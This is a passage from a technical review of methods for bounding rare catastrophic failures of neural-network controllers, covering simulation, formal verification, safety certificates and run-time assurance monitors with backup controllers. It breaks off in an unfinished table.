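The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to estimate the probability of rare failures without finding any. Its motivating example is a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit output is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random.

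Wu and Hilton at ARC first tried this on small language models. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next word, or part of a word, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. One of their methods splits the network's internal values into two uncorrelated parts. Treating these parts as independent lets the method combine every sampled value of one with every sampled value of the other, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) has since applied multilevel splitting to the same kind of problem.

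ARC made outperforming random sampling its main research goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this for a simple kind of network. The method starts with statistics of the input distribution, such as means and correlations, and calculates from the weights how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network.

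In a test on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times too small for that many samples to measure. But the networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs. Training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't capture, and ARC still needs a way to handle real inputs, whose distribution is known only from examples. A controller would add another difficulty because its outputs affect its later inputs through the vehicle.

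### The simulator and the assumed conditions

Every estimate from simulation depends on how well the simulator and the operational distribution match the real world. The ACAS X figures quoted by Lee and colleagues show how much the assumed conditions can matter. The sampling errors below assume that every encounter has equal weight.

| Set of simulated encounters | Number of encounters | Probability of a near-collision with ACAS X | Sampling error | Reduction compared with TCAS |
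|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6 million | 0.00017 | 3% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75 million | 0.00036 | 0.6% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 0.019 | 2% | 54% |

Although the sampling errors are all small, the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100 because the three sets contain different encounters. ACAS X did better than TCAS in all three sets. Simulation can therefore be good evidence that one system is safer than another, even when it gives no reliable failure rate for either.

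A controller's failure probability can also depend on conditions that developers consider minor, such as the time of day or dirt on a camera lens. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues tested a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a wing-mounted camera. Developers had trained it on simulated images from 9 a.m. It kept the aircraft near the centre line on most runs until about 1 p.m., when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway and the success rate fell sharply. A small black square added to the image to simulate dirt on the lens usually did little harm, but it caused large errors when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

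Sinha and colleagues warn that a mismatch between assumed and real conditions can make engineers overconfident, and suggest calculating the worst-case failure probability over a range of plausible distributions. In the simplest version, if no situation is more than ten times as common in reality as in the simulation, the true failure probability is at most ten times the estimate. This bound doesn't cover situations missing from the simulation, because multiplying their simulated frequency of zero by any factor still gives zero.

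Errors in the simulator, such as wrong tyre friction or unrealistic images, are harder to bound. Cleaveland and colleagues compared simulated trajectories with those of a more realistic system, and Feng and colleagues drove a real car on a test track among simulated traffic. Both approaches can reveal simulator errors that appear in ordinary driving. But directly checking a simulated failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would take about three million real runs without a failure, and simulation is meant to avoid that much real testing.

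Engineers can partly check a multilevel splitting estimate against fleet data, because real vehicles reach the first few levels fairly often. Suppose there are six levels, and the simulator gives a probability of 0.1 for reaching each one from the one before. A fleet that records 10,000 comparable situations should then reach the first level about 1,000 times, the second 100 times and the third ten times. Engineers can compare the observed counts with these predictions, but they have almost no data for the last three levels. If the true probability for each of those is 0.2, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶, and engineers could hardly detect the difference from the recorded situations.

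## Probability bounds for the whole control loop, since 2020

A million simulated runs can miss a failure that occurs only at untested inputs. *Formal verification* avoids this problem by proving a statement about every input in a region. Researchers first applied it to single network outputs and later to whole control loops. Since about 2020, they have also used it to calculate upper bounds on the probability that a vehicle controlled by a neural network reaches an unsafe state.

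### Proving what a network can output

In 2017, researchers used a new algorithm, Reluplex, to prove properties of networks trained on an early version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property is that the system always issues an alert when an intruder is directly ahead.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in the chosen region whose output breaks the property. Once it has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find a counterexample or show that none exists. Trying every on-off pattern would take far too long, so Reluplex fixes a neuron's state only when the search requires it.

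Faster verifiers calculate a range that is certain to contain every output but may be wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both carry an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates an output range of −1 to 1. If it splits the input range in half and checks each half separately, the output range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. Splitting the input into smaller pieces narrows the output range further, but there are more pieces to check.

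The safety of a flight depends on both the network's outputs and how the aircraft move afterwards, so *reachability analysis* covers the whole loop. It starts from a set of states, uses a verifier to find every command the network can give there, and calculates a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives a set for each later moment. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the aircraft can't reach one from any of the starting states.

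*Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) also uses reachability analysis during training. It trains a neural network to steer a robot among obstacles, penalising the network wherever the calculated set of reachable states overlaps unsafe ones. The method limits how far the robot can intrude into unsafe states, but not how often it does so.

Reachability analysis works poorly when disturbances are random. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that this analysis marks a state as reachable however unlikely the path to it is. In their model of an aircraft encounter, the intruder has three equally likely accelerations each second, so any particular 40-second sequence has a probability of (1/3)⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. If only one such sequence led to a collision, reachability analysis would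 still classify the system as unsafe, as it would if half of all encounters ended in a collision.

### From reachable states to probabilities

Katz and colleagues compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They explain the method with an agent on a slippery square that has a pit in the middle and a goal in the upper right corner. The agent chooses up, down, left or right, then moves one unit in that direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1.

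The calculation begins by dividing the square into cells. For each cell, a verifier lists every action that the network chooses somewhere inside it. A cell on the border between two choices may have both "up" and "right" on its list. The calculation then allows for the agent taking the worse of the two from any point in the cell.

The same pessimism applies to where the agent ends up. A move to the right from somewhere in the cell may end in any of several other cells, so the calculation uses the most dangerous of them. If P(c) is the bound on the probability of falling into the pit from cell c, then

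P(c) = max over actions a of [sum over outcomes i of pᵢ × max P(c′)]

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and the inner maximum covers all cells c′ in which that outcome can end. Cells that overlap the pit have P = 1. The others start at 0, and the computer applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

For example, suppose a cell lies to the left of the pit. The worst cells that the agent can reach from it by moving up, down, left and right have bounds of 0.02, 0.05, 0 and 0.13. The two actions on the cell's list then give

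Up: 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0 + 0.13) = 0.032
Right: 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.098

The cell's bound is 0.098 even if the network moves right from only one of its corners. Both assumptions can only raise the result, so the settled values are never too low. But any overestimate in one cell's bound also raises the bounds of the cells that lead to it.

Smaller cells reduce the excess, and Katz and colleagues split cells only where it helps. Before calling the verifier, their program runs the network at the corners of each cell and splits the cell immediately if the resulting actions differ. For their collision-avoidance networks, this took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for small cells of equal size. During the probability calculation, the program also splits any cell from which a single outcome could lead to cells with very different bounds.

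### A bound for collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues applied the method to networks loosely based on the version of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. The networks take as input the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Each of the nine possible previous recommendations has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons each.

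In the model, the pilot follows each recommendation a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The unsafe event is a near-collision, again defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table shows a simplified version in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The bound applies to encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

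| Difference between possible next cells that triggers a split | Cells | Computing time | Bound on near-collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such splitting | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, with extra splitting where actions differ | 12 million | 1 hour 46 minutes | 0.0268 |

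The first two calculations gave a bound of 1, which is correct but guarantees nothing. The calculation for the full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. It showed that the near-collision probability is below 0.0605 for every starting state at 40 seconds, and below 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight.

These are probabilities per encounter. An aircraft with one such encounter every 10,000 hours could have up to 6 × 10⁻⁶ near-collisions per hour, thousands of times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition. The collision rate would be lower, since not every near-collision is a collision, but that alone is unlikely to bring it down to the target.

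Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points and found probabilities close to the bounds for level flight. Most of the 4.7% bound therefore seems to come from the assumed behaviour of the aircraft, including pilots who manoeuvre the wrong way, and smaller cells would not remove it.

### Safety certificates

A *safety certificate* bounds the catastrophe probability without following the vehicle from step to step. It is a function B of the vehicle's state x that acts as a danger score, and it has three properties:

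- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, B rises by at most c per step on average.

The third property compares only consecutive steps, but it leads to a bound over any number of steps. Let τ be the step of the first catastrophe, if one occurs, and let the score B keep its value from step τ onward. The score starts at B(x₀) and rises by at most c per step on average, so after N steps its average over all possible runs is at most B(x₀) + cN.

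Every run that has ended in catastrophe has a frozen score of at least 1, and no run has a score below 0. If 2% of runs have ended in catastrophe, the average score must therefore be at least 0.02. The catastrophe probability can't exceed the average score:

Pr(τ ≤ N) ≤ B(x₀) + cN

The mean time to catastrophe follows from the same frozen score. The score can rise only during steps before the catastrophe, and the average number of such steps is at most E[τ], the mean time to catastrophe in steps. The average score therefore never exceeds B(x₀) + c × E[τ], however long the run. If a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, its probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, so

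1 ≤ B(x₀) + c × E[τ]
E[τ] ≥ (1 − B(x₀)) / c

If a catastrophe might never happen, the mean time is infinite and the inequality still holds.

Suppose B(x₀) = 10⁻⁶ and c = 10⁻⁹. Over N = 10⁴ steps, the catastrophe probability is at most

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The mean time to catastrophe is at least (1 − 10⁻⁶)/10⁻⁹, or almost exactly 10⁹ steps. At ten steps a second, the 10⁴ steps take 17 minutes and the 10⁹ steps take about 28,000 hours. After the small starting term, the bound grows by 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. To reduce that to 10⁻⁹ per hour, c would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

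A valid certificate can give a very loose bound. Suppose a car's distance x from the centre of its lane is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and a random gust with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres then pushes the car sideways. The car is unsafe when it is a metre or more from the centre. The simplest certificate is B(x) = x². Its expected value at the next step is 0.81x² + 0.01, so c = 0.01, and a car that starts in the centre takes at least 100 steps on average to leave the lane.

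If the gusts follow a bell curve, B(x) = x⁴ is also a certificate and gives c = 0.002, which raises the bound to about 500 steps. The true mean time the car stays in its lane is more than 100,000 steps. Both bounds are valid, but an engineer with only these two certificates would greatly underestimate this time.

### Finding a certificate for a neural network

The third property is difficult to check when a neural network determines the vehicle's next state. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the safe states into cells and, in each cell, bounds the network's output above and below with linear functions. An optimiser then searches for a fourth-degree polynomial B that has all three properties for any output within these bounds, and makes B(x₀) + cN as small as possible.

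Their network models the controller and the vehicle together, with Gaussian noise added at each step. The table shows some of their results. The reported values of c and the safety probability fit the formula only for N = 1, so the guarantees cover a single step.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Cells | Computing time | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
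| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 120 | 5 seconds | 99.5% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 | 1,920 | 6 minutes | 49.2% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 1 | 3,840 | 3.7 hours | 59.9% |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 | 1,728 | 2.9 hours | 0% |
| Double pendulum | 6 | 1 | 288 | 26 minutes | 8.8% |

The method couldn't prove anything about the wheeled robot, so the 0% result doesn't show that the robot is dangerous. Even the best result, for the pendulum with one hidden layer, has c = 0.005, which bounds the mean time to catastrophe at only about 200 steps.

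Where the guarantee was below 95%, Mazouz and colleagues added a corrective command that steers the system towards states where B is low. For the wheeled robot, this reduced c to 10⁻⁶ and raised the guarantee to 95.1%. The remaining 4.9% comes almost entirely from B(x₀). The mean time to catastrophe is therefore at least 26 hours at ten steps a second, but the proof still allows a 4.9% chance of catastrophe in the first step.

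The proof also applies only to the network that models the vehicle, so it doesn't cover cases where the real vehicle skids in a way the network never learned.

A certificate can also be a neural network, which can take more complicated shapes than a fourth-degree polynomial. Training adjusts its weights to reduce violations of the three properties at sampled states. The properties must also hold between the samples, which a low training error doesn't prove, so a verifier has to check whole cells. Any violation it finds can serve as a new training example.

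Another way to cover the gaps is to bound how fast the functions involved can change. Vlantis and colleagues describe earlier work that learned certificates for deterministic systems from expert demonstrations. They note that this method needs dense samples and bounds on these rates of change, both of which are hard to obtain in practice.

For a very small catastrophe probability, the samples would have to be extremely close together. Suppose the average rise in B changes by at most 5 for each unit of distance between states. A sample must then satisfy the third property with a margin of 5d to cover a state at distance d. But B can't fall below zero, so at a sample where B = 10⁻⁶ the margin can't be much more than 10⁻⁶. Every state in that area would therefore have to be within about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of a sample.

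### Mean first-passage time

The mean time to catastrophe is an example of a *mean first-passage time*, the expected time until a random process first enters a given set of states. For a walking robot, it is the expected number of steps before the first fall. If m(x) is the mean from state x, then m is 0 in the fallen state, and elsewhere

m(x) = 1 + average of m over the possible next states

Suppose a robot walking steadily stumbles on 1% of steps. On the step after a stumble, it recovers with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. The two equations are

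m(steady) = 1 + 0.99 m(steady) + 0.01 m(stumbling)
m(stumbling) = 1 + 0.9 m(steady)

Their solution is 1,010 steps from steady walking and 910 after a stumble.

These values also give a certificate with an exact bound on the mean time to a fall. Setting B(x) = 1 − m(x)/1,010 makes B equal to 0 for steady walking, 0.099 after a stumble and 1 after a fall. B then rises by exactly c = 1/1,010 per step on average, so the bound on the mean time is 1,010 steps, the true value. The corresponding bound on the probability of a fall within 100 steps is 9.9%, slightly above the true 9.4%. Loose bounds on the mean time therefore come from the limited choice of functions B or from loose bounds on the network, not from the certificate argument itself.

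A real robot has a continuum of states, and nobody can write down m(x) exactly. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) use the distribution of the first exit time instead of its mean. The survival function R(T) is the probability that this time exceeds T. They warn that risk can still build up when a controller only keeps it small at each moment. Their method calculates the long-term safety probability in advance and restricts each command to keep that probability high enough.

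In continuous time, the safety probability satisfies a differential equation similar to the one for heat spreading through a moving fluid. *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation* (Wang and Nakahira, 2023) trains a neural network to fit both this equation and a limited number of simulation results. In a one-dimensional test with a known answer, the network's average error was 0.003. Such a network can extend simulation results to states that were not simulated, but it provides an estimate rather than a certificate, and an error of 0.003 is too large to resolve a probability of 10⁻⁹.

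### Spacecraft guidance with Taylor polynomials

In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) analyse the whole loop for two spacecraft manoeuvres. They insert the network into the equations of motion and calculate a polynomial that gives the outcome of the flight as a function of the starting position. This requires a smooth network, so its neurons use sine functions instead of functions that switch on and off.

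The polynomial makes it easy to bound the outcome for all starting positions in a region. If every variable runs from −1 to 1, no term can exceed the size of its coefficient. For example, 0.5 + 0.3x − 0.1x² can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so it must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Its true range is 0.1 to 0.7, so the bound is safe but too wide.

A polynomial is accurate only near the point around which it was calculated. When the estimated error gets too large, the program splits the region in two and calculates a new polynomial for each half. With the fourth-degree polynomials used here, halving the region reduces the error bound by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

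In the first manoeuvre, the network guides a spacecraft to a target in orbit. The starting position varies by up to 55 metres in one direction and 150 metres in the other. A flight counts as safe if a combined measure of the errors in position and speed at closest approach stays within a limit based on 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second. The program divided the starting region into 35 parts, and 30 of them, covering 92.2% of the region, stayed within the limit.

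The 92.2% is a share of the starting region, not a probability. At most 7.8% of flights would exceed the limit if every starting position were equally likely, but the share could be much higher if most flights started near one of the failing edges. A part that fails may also contain many safe starting positions, because one bad point or one loose bound is enough to reject it.

The second manoeuvre is a transfer from Earth to Mars lasting about 1,114 days. The network had to bring the spacecraft into the region where Mars's gravity dominates, with a relative speed of no more than about 326 metres per second. The program divided the starting region into 478 parts. In two directions, even the smallest displacement from the planned starting position put the spacecraft in a part that failed. Evans and Armellin suggest that such a controller may need further training before it is safe to use.

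These calculations vary only the starting position and include no random disturbances during the flight. The error bound is not rigorous, because Evans and Armellin estimate the part that the polynomial leaves out by extrapolating the trend in the sizes of its terms, and the next term could be larger than the extrapolated value.

### Probabilistic hulls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate a probability for a single network output. They assume that the inputs follow a bell-curve distribution and divide the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. A verifier marks a box as safe if every input in it gives a safe output, as unsafe if every input gives an unsafe one, and otherwise as unknown. The probability of a safe output must then lie between two limits:

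lower limit = total probability of the safe boxes
upper limit = 1 − total probability of the unsafe boxes

If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.95 and the unsafe ones 0.01, the probability of a safe output lies between 0.95 and 0.99. To narrow this interval, the program repeatedly splits the unknown box with the highest probability. It samples inputs near the border between safe and unsafe outputs and uses them to choose splits that follow it.

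The tests on ACAS Xu covered nine networks and one property, which forbids the network from choosing "clear of conflict" in certain situations. The intervals were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took between 47 seconds and 6.4 minutes to calculate. A simpler method that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks.

The other test used rocket-landing networks with nine inputs. When the rocket tilts too far to one side, the network must fire at least one thruster or swivel the engine in the direction that corrects the tilt. The intervals were 0.079 to 0.65 wide. The widest is almost useless to an engineer, although an earlier method's interval for the same case was even wider, at 0.72.

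The result is also not a crash probability, because a rocket can recover from one wrong command and can still crash after a series of commands that each satisfy the property. The table separates this work from the studies of whole loops.

| Work | What the result covers | Inputs or state variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One network output, with random inputs | 5 and 9 | Safe-output probability within an interval 0.015 to 0.65 wide |
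| Katz and colleagues | Whole loop, with random accelerations | 4, plus the previous recommendation | At most 0.0605 near-collisions per encounter |
| Mazouz and colleagues | Whole loop as imitated by a network, with random noise | 2 to 6 | 0% to 99.5% guaranteed safe for one step, before correction |
| Evans and Armellin | Whole loop, with an uncertain starting position | 4 and 7 | 92.2% of the starting region within limits for the orbital manoeuvre |

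### State variables and camera images

All four methods divide a space into regions, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as it does when engineers test a network range by range. In the simplified collision example, splitting only the critical cells reduced the total from 236 million cells to 12 million, but Katz and colleagues note that the growth remains exponential in the worst case.

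They also say that their method won't scale to controllers that take images as input. A small black-and-white image of 200 by 200 pixels gives the controller 40,000 inputs, and halving the range of each once would produce 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells. Most of those cells contain only visual noise that no camera would record. To exclude them, engineers would need a mathematical description of every realistic image.

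One possible way to keep the state to a few variables is to leave the camera out of the calculation and treat its mistakes as random errors in the measured position. But this assumes an answer to the hardest question about perception, which is what errors the camera makes. The bound is valid only if the assumed errors are realistic, including how often the same error persists from one frame to the next.

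### The assumed disturbances

These probability bounds all depend on a model of random events. In the lane example, the standard deviation of the gusts was 0.1 metres. If the real figure were 0.15 metres, the car would spend about 280 times as much of its time outside the lane, assuming it kept driving after each departure.

The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose there is no gust on 99% of steps, but on the other 1% a gust pushes the car a full metre to the left or right. The standard deviation is still 0.1 metres. A car in the centre stays there until the first gust and then leaves the lane, after 100 steps on average. This equals the bound from B(x) = x², which holds for any gusts that average zero and have a standard deviation of at most 0.1 metres, whatever came before. The tighter bound of 500 steps assumed a bell curve, so it would be wrong here. A looser certificate can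 therefore be safer when engineers know little about the disturbances.

The collision-avoidance model could also err in either direction. It assumes that pilots accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time, which probably makes the result too pessimistic. But it also assumes that the intruder chooses a new acceleration independently every second, so the probability that it accelerates upwards throughout a given ten seconds is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Real pilots who begin a climb usually continue it. If an intruder accelerated upwards for ten seconds in one encounter out of 1,000, the model would understate the frequency of this behaviour by a factor of about 60, and the proven bound might not hold for real encounters.

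## Monitors and backup controllers

Proving that a neural network is safe becomes impractical when its input is a camera image. Engineers can instead limit what the network can do. A simpler *monitor* checks the network while it runs. When the monitor detects danger, it hands control to a *backup controller*, usually one designed by conventional methods. If the monitor and the backup always work, the vehicle stays safe however bad the network's commands are.

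### From Simplex to run-time assurance

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed this arrangement in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*, for control software too complex to verify. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) reports that in many early versions, the complex controller, monitor and backup shared one processor and operating system. A fault in the operating system could therefore stop all three. Later versions put the monitor and backup on a separate computer.

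Aviation engineers call the general approach *run-time assurance*. The standards body ASTM published the first standard for using it in unmanned aircraft and based that standard on Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the standard's second version also allows designs that adjust a command instead of switching controllers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying neural controllers, until engineers can prove more about the networks themselves.

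The US Air Force uses run-time assurance with human pilots. Since 2014, a system called Auto GCAS, which contains no neural network, has taken control of F-16s that were about to hit the ground. It has saved 13 pilots, according to the 2023 paper. These rescues show that the method can work in service, but calculating a failure rate would also require counting the times the system should have acted and didn't.

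### One switching decision

Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The car's state is *recoverable* if the distance to the lorry is at least the stopping distance at its current speed.

Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor calculates where the network's next command would take the car. When the car is 43 metres from the lorry, the network commands a steady speed. This would bring the car to 41 metres, where the backup could still stop it in time, so the monitor allows the command. At 41 metres, the same command would bring the car to 39 metres, which is too close to stop in time. The monitor rejects the command, the backup brakes, and the car stops one metre from the lorry.

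If the monitor switched to the backup only when the car was 10 metres from the lorry, the car would still hit it at 17 metres per second, even with the backup braking as hard as it could. The monitor therefore has to predict whether the backup could still recover after the next command, not just check whether the car is safe now.

Jagtap and colleagues also allow for a computer that crashes and restarts. During the restart, the brakes and steering hold the last command they received. The monitor in Jagtap and colleagues' design accepts a command only if it meets three conditions:

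1. After one control cycle, the vehicle is in a recoverable state.
2. After one control cycle and a full restart, it is also in a recoverable state.
3. It stays within its safety limits throughout that time.

If a restart takes one second, the car could travel at a steady speed for 1.1 seconds, or 22 metres, before the backup can brake. The monitor must then reject that command at any distance below 62 metres. If the restart takes long enough, some vehicles have no recoverable states.

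The design needs only one processor, and developers need to verify only the backup, the monitor and the small program that passes on their commands. Jagtap and colleagues tested it by injecting faults into controllers for an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter. They assume that the hardware is reliable and that a fault can stop the monitor or the backup from producing output but never change that output.

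The backup can also be a neural network if the monitor checks its plans. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a design in which the backup repeatedly computes paths to a state known to be safe, such as hovering for a drone. The monitor stores each path that passes its check. If the backup later fails to find a new one, the vehicle follows the last stored path.

### The catastrophe rate with a monitor

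Let λ be the rate of unsafe commands, meaning those that would lead to a catastrophe if nothing intervened. The monitor's coverage c is the probability that it catches such a command in time, by analogy with coverage for hardware faults. The backup then fails to recover with probability q. A catastrophe follows if the monitor misses the command, or if it catches the command and the backup fails:

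catastrophe rate = λ[(1 − c) + cq]

If the network gives one unsafe command every 1,000 hours, λ is 10⁻³ per hour. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expression in brackets can be at most

10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

The monitor and the backup together may therefore fail on only one unsafe command in a million. The table shows the result for several combinations at λ = 10⁻³ per hour.

| Coverage c | Backup failure q | Catastrophes per hour | Mean time to catastrophe |
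|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50,000 hours |
| 99.9999% | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million hours |
| 99.99995% | 0.00005% | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |

Improving the monitor from 99% to 99.9999% only halves the catastrophe rate if the backup still fails in 1% of cases.

Adding a monitor doesn't by itself reduce the road or flight testing needed. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per unsafe command with 95% confidence, the monitor and backup would have to handle about three million unsafe commands without a failure. At one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, this would take three billion hours, the same as testing the whole system directly.

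Engineers can test the monitor by feeding it unsafe commands instead of waiting for the network to make mistakes. At one command per second, three million tests take about 35 days. If the monitor and backup controller are simple, engineers may also be able to prove that they work in every state they cover. In these tests, however, the artificial commands have to resemble the network's real mistakes and occur in the same situations.

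### Needless switching

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the monitor switches needlessly μ times per hour, and each needless switch, such as hard braking on a motorway, causes a catastrophe with probability r, the total becomes

catastrophe rate = λ[(1 − c) + cq] + μr

If the monitor raises one false alarm every 100 hours and r = 10⁻⁶, the last term is 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is ten times the target, even if the monitor and backup never fail when needed.

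Switching earlier gives the backup more time to recover, which lowers q, but it usually raises μ. In the lorry example, a monitor with an extra 20 metres of margin would also brake in many cases where the network was about to brake anyway. Auto GCAS is designed to switch late, only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it interferes less with the mission.

### A lookup table for the network's mistakes

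Engineers can find many of a collision-avoidance network's mistakes before the aircraft flies. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used two open-source systems, HCAS for turning advice and VCAS for climb and descent advice, which are simplified versions of early ACAS X prototypes. The systems' original tables list the right advice at every point of a grid of situations, so Christensen and colleagues ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong.

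In flight, the program rounds the situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the store of corrections, the program returns the stored advice. Otherwise, it uses the network.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
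| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined program gives the same advice as the table at every grid point. Checking every point is stronger evidence than any number of random tests, which can only estimate the network's errors. The program runs in under 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and the system needs new advice only once a second.

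The guarantee holds only at grid points. Between them, the original systems interpolate, whereas this one uses the advice for the nearest point, so their advice may differ. An earlier safety net came with a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Collisions are also possible where the system agrees with the table, because the table's advice sometimes fails.

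Christensen and colleagues compare their totals, 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, with the 4 GiB or more needed for ACAS X's own tables, which cover far more situations. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would give the same answers for the simplified systems in about 2 MiB (HCAS) and 35 MiB (VCAS), so the networks save no memory at this scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, but warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger than theirs.

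The method requires a complete list of right answers, which doesn't exist for camera images.

### A neural wingman with three safeguards

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test before anyone built the system. In the test, a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft, either a modified F-16 or a Learjet, into formation with a piloted lead aircraft.

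The first of three safeguards is a filter that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. It changes the network's command as little as possible. Let h be the distance to a boundary and ḣ its rate of change. The filter sends the command closest to the network's that satisfies

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero at the boundary and grows with distance. If α(h) = 0.5h per second, the aircraft may approach the boundary at up to 50 metres per second from 100 metres away, but at only 5 metres per second from 10 metres away. A real aircraft can't change its speed instantly, so the designers must replace the plain distance with a function that also accounts for speed and leaves a safe command available in every permitted state.

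The second safeguard switches control to a pilot if quantities such as airspeed or angle of attack leave a restricted range. The third is the pilot, who watches throughout and can take over at any time.

The analysis used a method from Nancy Leveson, whose objection to failure probabilities for software applies here too. It looks for unsafe interactions between parts as well as broken parts. For each signal, Hobbs and colleagues considered what would happen if it were wrong, missing or badly timed, and wrote requirements to prevent the harm. They found several ways to defeat the safeguards without any mistake by the network:

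- The filter could send a speed in feet per second to a device that expects knots.
- Its calculation could take too long and deliver the command late.
- Someone could switch the filter off and then on again when the aircraft was already too close to the lead, where no safe command might exist.

In the formula, such problems reduce c or raise q. The analysis doesn't estimate how often they would happen, and it leaves designers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. It therefore helps identify what a calculation of c and q must include, but it can't show that the aircraft meets a numerical target.

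### A backup that adds another risk

A backup controller can prevent one kind of accident and make another more likely. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in a motorway simulator in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They trained a neural network to drive in conditions without delays, then delayed its observations and actions. Its probability of leaving the lane was 0.01% with a fixed delay of 0.1 seconds and 54% with a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds.

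The monitor measures how long the network's observation takes to arrive. If it takes longer than 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, depending on the setting, one of two rule-based controllers takes over. These controllers use only the distance to other vehicles and the time to collision.

To choose the settings, Su and colleagues used *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates the probabilities of outcomes from a model of states and transitions. Their model was a Markov chain with added choices of waiting time and backup. The program searched for the mix of settings that came closest to a set of limits on collision risk, lane departures and use of the backups. Su and colleagues then tested this mix in the simulator with random delays.

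| Average delay | Time to collision, network alone | Time to collision, with backups | Lane departure, network alone | Lane departure, with backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
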